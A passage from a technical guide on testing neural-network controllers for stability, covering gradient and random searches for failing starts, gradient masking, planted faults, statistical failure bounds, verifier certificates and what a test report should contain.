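If neighbouring starts fail too, the failure is more likely to occur on the real plant. To find the boundary between passing and failing starts, the tester can pick a start that passes and repeatedly halve the gap between it and the failing one. Ten runs narrow the gap by a factor of about a thousand. Repeating this with a finer integration step shows how far numerical error moves the boundary. If the boundary moves much less than its distance from the failing start, numerical error did not cause the failure.

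That distance also indicates how often an experiment would reproduce the failure. Suppose the starting state of the plant in the two-state example can be set with an error whose standard deviation is 0.01. Aiming at (0.51, 0) then produces a failure in 84% of attempts, and aiming at (0.501, 0) in only 54%. If passes and failures alternate irregularly around the start, the response probably jumps or is chaotic, and the tester should report the share of nearby starts that fail.

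Some failures come from how the run starts. Suppose the rod starts with a velocity of 2 radians per second, and the program fills the network's memory with two copies of the first picture. These pictures show a rod at rest, although a real camera would have recorded a turn of 0.04 radians between them. The tester can check whether this caused the failure by rendering the earlier picture at the angle the rod would have had 0.02 seconds before. If the run now succeeds, the failure came from the test set-up.

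The tester should also check whether the plant could ever reach the failing state. One method is to start from normal operation and search for an allowed disturbance that brings the plant there, minimising the distance to the failing state. If the search finds no disturbance that brings the plant close, the failing run still refutes a claim about every state in the set, but the engineers may decide that the set was too large. The search is unnecessary if the state is physically impossible, for instance because it puts a joint beyond its mechanical stop or a foot below the floor.

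### Four explanations for an empty search

If the search finds nothing, the loop may be stable on the whole set. Otherwise the search missed a failure, and there are three common reasons for that:

| Explanation | Typical sign in the records | Test |
|---|---|---|
| the loop is stable on the set | all searches end at the same few maxima, well below the tolerance | enlarge the set until failures appear |
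| the searches stopped at local maxima | restarts end at many different values | add restarts and count the maxima reached only once |
| the gradient was uninformative | steps along the gradient often fail to raise the objective | compare predicted and measured changes, then try another kind of search |
| the budget was too small | the objective was still rising at the last update | double the number of updates |

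**Enlarging the set** shows whether the search can make this loop fail at all. The bisection in the two-state example does this automatically, because it rejects a radius of 0.422 before settling on 0.415. But failures just outside the set may be much easier to find than a separate pocket of failures inside it, so this test can't rule out such a pocket.

**Counting maxima** gives a rough estimate of the chance that another restart would find a new one. This estimate, called the Good–Turing estimate in statistics, is the share of searches that ended at a maximum no other search reached. The reasoning is that if any one search had been run last, it would have found a new maximum only if no other search had reached that maximum. If 20 searches reach four maxima, with 9, 7, 3 and 1 searches ending at each, the estimate is 1/20, or 5%.

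**Doubling the number of updates** can show that a search that seemed to have reached a maximum was only starting slowly. In the two-state example with r = 0.45, T = 2 and δ = 0.01, a search from (0.001, 0.45) starts almost exactly at the balanced point on the second axis. With exact gradients and the closed-form step, ten updates raise the objective by only 4%, from 0.0046 to 0.0048. The objective passes the tolerance at the fourteenth update, which a tester who stopped after ten would have missed.

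**Comparing predicted and measured changes** works here as it does for co-state gradients, and takes only one extra run. A short step αĝ along the estimated gradient ĝ should raise the objective by about α|ĝ|². If the measured rise is near zero or varies wildly, the cause is probably noise or a jump. Vanishing gradients also fail this test once the predicted rise is smaller than the simulator's error.

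### When defences only appeared to work

In image classification, searches that found no failures have misled people before. Many defences against adversarial images resisted gradient attacks only because they made the gradient useless for finding such images, which still existed. This problem is known as gradient masking.

Uesato and colleagues attacked such defences with simultaneous perturbation in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). Their program averages the gradient estimates from many vectors of ±1 before each projected step. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, reports that this attack broke many defences.

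Uesato and colleagues considered the choice of gradient-free method fairly unimportant. They point out that any attack gives a lower bound on the true risk. Likewise, in stability testing, the highest objective any search finds is a lower bound on the true maximum. A tester who uses several methods should therefore keep the worst result across them, not the average.

An attack with exact gradients has more information than one without, so it should almost always do better. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore treats the opposite result as strong evidence of gradient masking. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) applied this check to its strongest classifier. Accuracy fell to 61.1% under projected gradient descent, which uses exact gradients, and to 64.9% under simultaneous perturbation, which found a worse change for relatively few pictures. Gradient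 masking is thus unlikely to explain the classifier's robustness, though both attacks could still have missed harmful changes.

The check could take 655,360 evaluations for one picture, with 40 steps, 8,192 vectors per step and two evaluations per vector. A search over a few state variables needs far fewer.

Even if all the gradients in stability testing are estimated from simulation outcomes, finite differences with a tiny h have much the same weakness at jumps as exact derivatives. It is more useful to compare the gradient search with one that samples points further away, such as Gaussian smoothing with a large h, an evolutionary search or random sampling. If random sampling reaches higher objectives than the gradient search with the same number of runs, the gradient is not helping.

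According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the gradient-free attacks of the time did poorly against classifiers that behave randomly. Similarly, a controller that chooses its actions randomly can look robust when tested without exact gradients, because the noise makes the gradient hard to estimate. In a simulator, fixing the random seed removes this problem.

### Planted faults and controllers known to fail

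To measure how well a search works, the tester can run it on a loop known to contain a failure, with the same budget and settings as in the real test. One way to create such a loop is to lower the motor's torque limit or delay its commands until the system no longer recovers from some starts in the set. The objective then usually rises towards the failures, so a working gradient search should find them.

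A small isolated pocket of failures is harder to find. The tester can create one by making the simulator report a failure whenever a run starts within 0.02 of a randomly chosen point. If the set is a disc of radius 0.4, the pocket covers 0.25% of its area. The objective outside the pocket is unchanged, so the gradient there contains no information about it, and the search succeeds only if one of its runs happens to start inside. About 1,200 uniformly random starts would hit the pocket with 95% probability. A tester concerned about such pockets should move part of the budget from the gradient search to random starts.

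Finding one planted fault is weak evidence that the search works, because it may have found the fault by luck. If the search finds all of 20 independently placed faults, we can be 95% confident that its chance of finding another fault of the same kind is at least 86%. The real controller may still fail in a way that resembles none of the planted faults.

Controllers that really are unstable make more realistic test cases. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues trained networks to control a nonlinear system described by a partial differential equation. A surprisingly large fraction of these networks didn't stabilise the system, although they imitated the optimal controller accurately on test data. They are good test cases because they have the same structure and training as the successful ones. Most projects also have saved versions of the controller from early in training, and many of these fail.

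These weaker controllers can also guide the search. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) presents a method that learns from less robust controllers which situations tend to cause failures, then tests the final controller mostly in those situations. In experiments with a simulated humanoid and simulated driving, this found failures in minutes to hours instead of days. The simplest version is to start some searches of the final controller from the starting states in which earlier controllers failed.

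### What random runs add

Suppose the tester draws N starting states independently from a fixed distribution, and all N runs pass. If a random start fails with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ᴺ. With 95% confidence, we can rule out every p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N.

If 100 runs produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure probability is about 3% at 95% confidence. With 10,000 runs, it is about 0.03%. The confidence level means that if the true probability were above the limit, fewer than one test in twenty would end without a failure. If exactly one of N runs fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/N, and the claim that every starting state is safe is false.

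The bound holds only for the distribution that produced the starts. In the two-state example, a test set of radius 0.51 reaches slightly beyond the region of attraction. The share of starts that diverge depends heavily on how the tester draws them:

| Distribution of the starts | Share that diverges |
|---|---|
| uniform on the circle of radius 0.51 | 15% |
| uniform within the disc of radius 0.51 | 0.4% |
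| normal around the origin, standard deviation 0.1 in each coordinate | less than 0.0001% |

If a tester drew a hundred starts uniformly from the disc, there would be a 68% chance that all of them converged. The 3% limit would then be correct, but the tester would have missed failures that a gradient search reaches in a few steps. To estimate how often the controller fails in service, a tester should draw starts as they occur in service. If someone else may choose the start, or if one failure is unacceptable, the worst case matters more than the failure rate.

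### Why the runs of a gradient search give no such bound

The derivation multiplies N equal probabilities, which requires the runs to be independent draws from the same distribution. A gradient search chooses each start from the outcomes of earlier runs. Hundreds of its runs may lie along a few paths to the same maximum and provide almost no information about the rest of the set. A search with 1,000 runs and no failures therefore does not show that at most 0.3% of starts fail.

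Complete searches, however, can be independent of each other. If 20 searches from independent random starts all find no failure, the chance that another such search would find one is at most 14%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the search method and does not limit how many starts fail.

A tester can also focus on situations where failure is likely and still estimate its probability, as *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* does. The standard way is to draw starts from a known distribution that favours suspicious situations, and to weight each failure by how much less likely its start is under the original distribution. If the test draws a situation ten times as often as it occurs in service, a failure there counts as a tenth of a failure. This doesn't work for an ordinary gradient search, because nobody knows how likely it is to visit a given start.

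The simplest solution is to split the budget. If half of the N runs are independent random starts and all of them pass, the limit is 6/N, whatever the tester does with the other half. The tester must fix the set before drawing these starts. Someone who finds a failure, shrinks the set and samples again has several chances to get a clean result by luck. To correct for up to k rounds of fresh samples, the tester can replace the 3 in the limit with ln(20k). For seven rounds, the limit when all N runs are random starts rises from 3/N to 4.9/N.

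### What a certificate adds

A certificate covers every state in a set, including states nobody simulated. But it needs equations for the whole loop, so it is not available for a controller that steers by rendered images. In *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, Song, Wang and Yang (2026) look for sets that the state never leaves once inside. They consider a controller that a vendor has already finished and submitted to an authority, so the proof has to work without retraining it.

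Like Yang and colleagues, they use α,β-CROWN, here to check whether every state in a box leads to a next state in the same box. The verifier has three possible answers:

- "True" proves that every state in the box stays there.
- "False" proves that at least one state leaves the box in the next step.
- "Unknown" means that the verifier reached its time limit or could not decide.

The loop may still be stable after a result of "false", because a differently shaped set around the same equilibrium may pass. Song and colleagues train an invertible network that warps the coordinates, so that a box in the new coordinates can correspond to a curved set in the old ones. They found a proven set for every system they tried, while a baseline adapted from a related method found none. Such a set proves safety if it contains no unsafe state, but it does not prove that the state converges, because an oscillation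 can stay inside the set forever.

The training methods that attack single time steps use a gradient search to look for violations and a verifier to determine whether any remain. In Junnarkar and colleagues' version, the program tries to enlarge the region once the sampled points have satisfied the conditions for a set number of consecutive training rounds. When the region stops growing, the program runs the verifier. In this procedure, a search that finds no violations indicates only that the verifier has a good chance of succeeding.

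Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, add the states with the largest violations to the training data. A solver then searches for any state where the Lyapunov function is not positive or does not decrease. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no such state exists in the bounded region it searched. The solver has trouble near the equilibrium, so they exclude a small ball there and prove stability inside it from a linear approximation of the loop.

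Hu and colleagues fit the plant's equations to recorded data and assume that the true equations combine functions from a known list. Their robust version covers every model consistent with noisy data. If a relevant function is missing from the list, the proof no longer applies to the real plant, so runs on the actual plant or the original simulator are still useful after a successful proof.

### A final test that found counterexamples in seven of twelve runs

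*Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* combines a proof with sampling. A verifier checks a small set around the path the robot should follow. A much larger set surrounds it, defined by a learned function that should decrease along every trajectory. A counterexample is a state from which the function has not decreased after 1, 2, 4 or 8 units of time.

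The method searches for counterexamples during training and afterwards tests the best versions on half a million new states. It shrinks the set until it contains none of the known counterexamples. A final test draws another million states at random. This test found a new counterexample in seven of the twelve runs, including all four with the quadrotor, so the set had to shrink again. In one quadrotor run, the limit that defines the set dropped from 0.30 to 0.12.

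The twelve runs cover only three problems, but they show that an extensive search may prove little when it finds no counterexample. Even the final test missed some. In a separate check, the study drew a million new states for each problem and simulated those that lay in any of the four estimated sets. For each problem, the simulation from one state left the allowed region, and simulations with steps 4 and 16 times smaller confirmed all three failures.

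The study found one failure in a million samples and concludes, with 99.9999% confidence, that unsafe states in the combined sets occupy at most 0.0017% of the whole test range. For the quadrotor, the combined set fills about 14% of that range, so up to 0.012% of the set itself could be unsafe. A report should therefore specify whether each percentage is a share of the test range or of the combined set.

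The separate check was necessary because counterexamples to the learned function can be rare even when a large share of all starts is unsafe. This can happen when the function fails to decrease only in a narrow region that trajectories from many starts pass through.

### What to include in a test report

A reader should be able to repeat the test and see how much effort went into finding a failure. The report should contain:

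- the exact claim, with the set of starts, permitted disturbances, horizon and tolerance
- the versions of the controller and simulator, the integration step, the control rate, the initial memory and the random seeds
- the gradient estimator, perturbation size, update rule, number of restarts and total number of runs
- every confirmed failure at full numerical precision, with the checks it passed, and any failures that remain unconfirmed
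- the highest objective found, where it occurred and whether it was still rising
- the planted faults and unstable controllers that the search found, and those it missed
- the number of independent random runs, their distribution and the resulting bound
- any certificate, with the equations and the region it covers.

For the two-state example, the conclusion could read: "We tested whether the state's squared norm is at most 0.01 after two seconds for every start within 0.415 of the equilibrium. A bisection with 789 runs found no violation at this radius. The highest value was 0.0097, from a start near (0.415, 0), and the search found violations at a radius of 0.422. Another 1,000 starts, drawn uniformly from the disc, all passed, which limits the share of failing starts to 0.3% with 95% confidence. We have no proof for the remaining starts."
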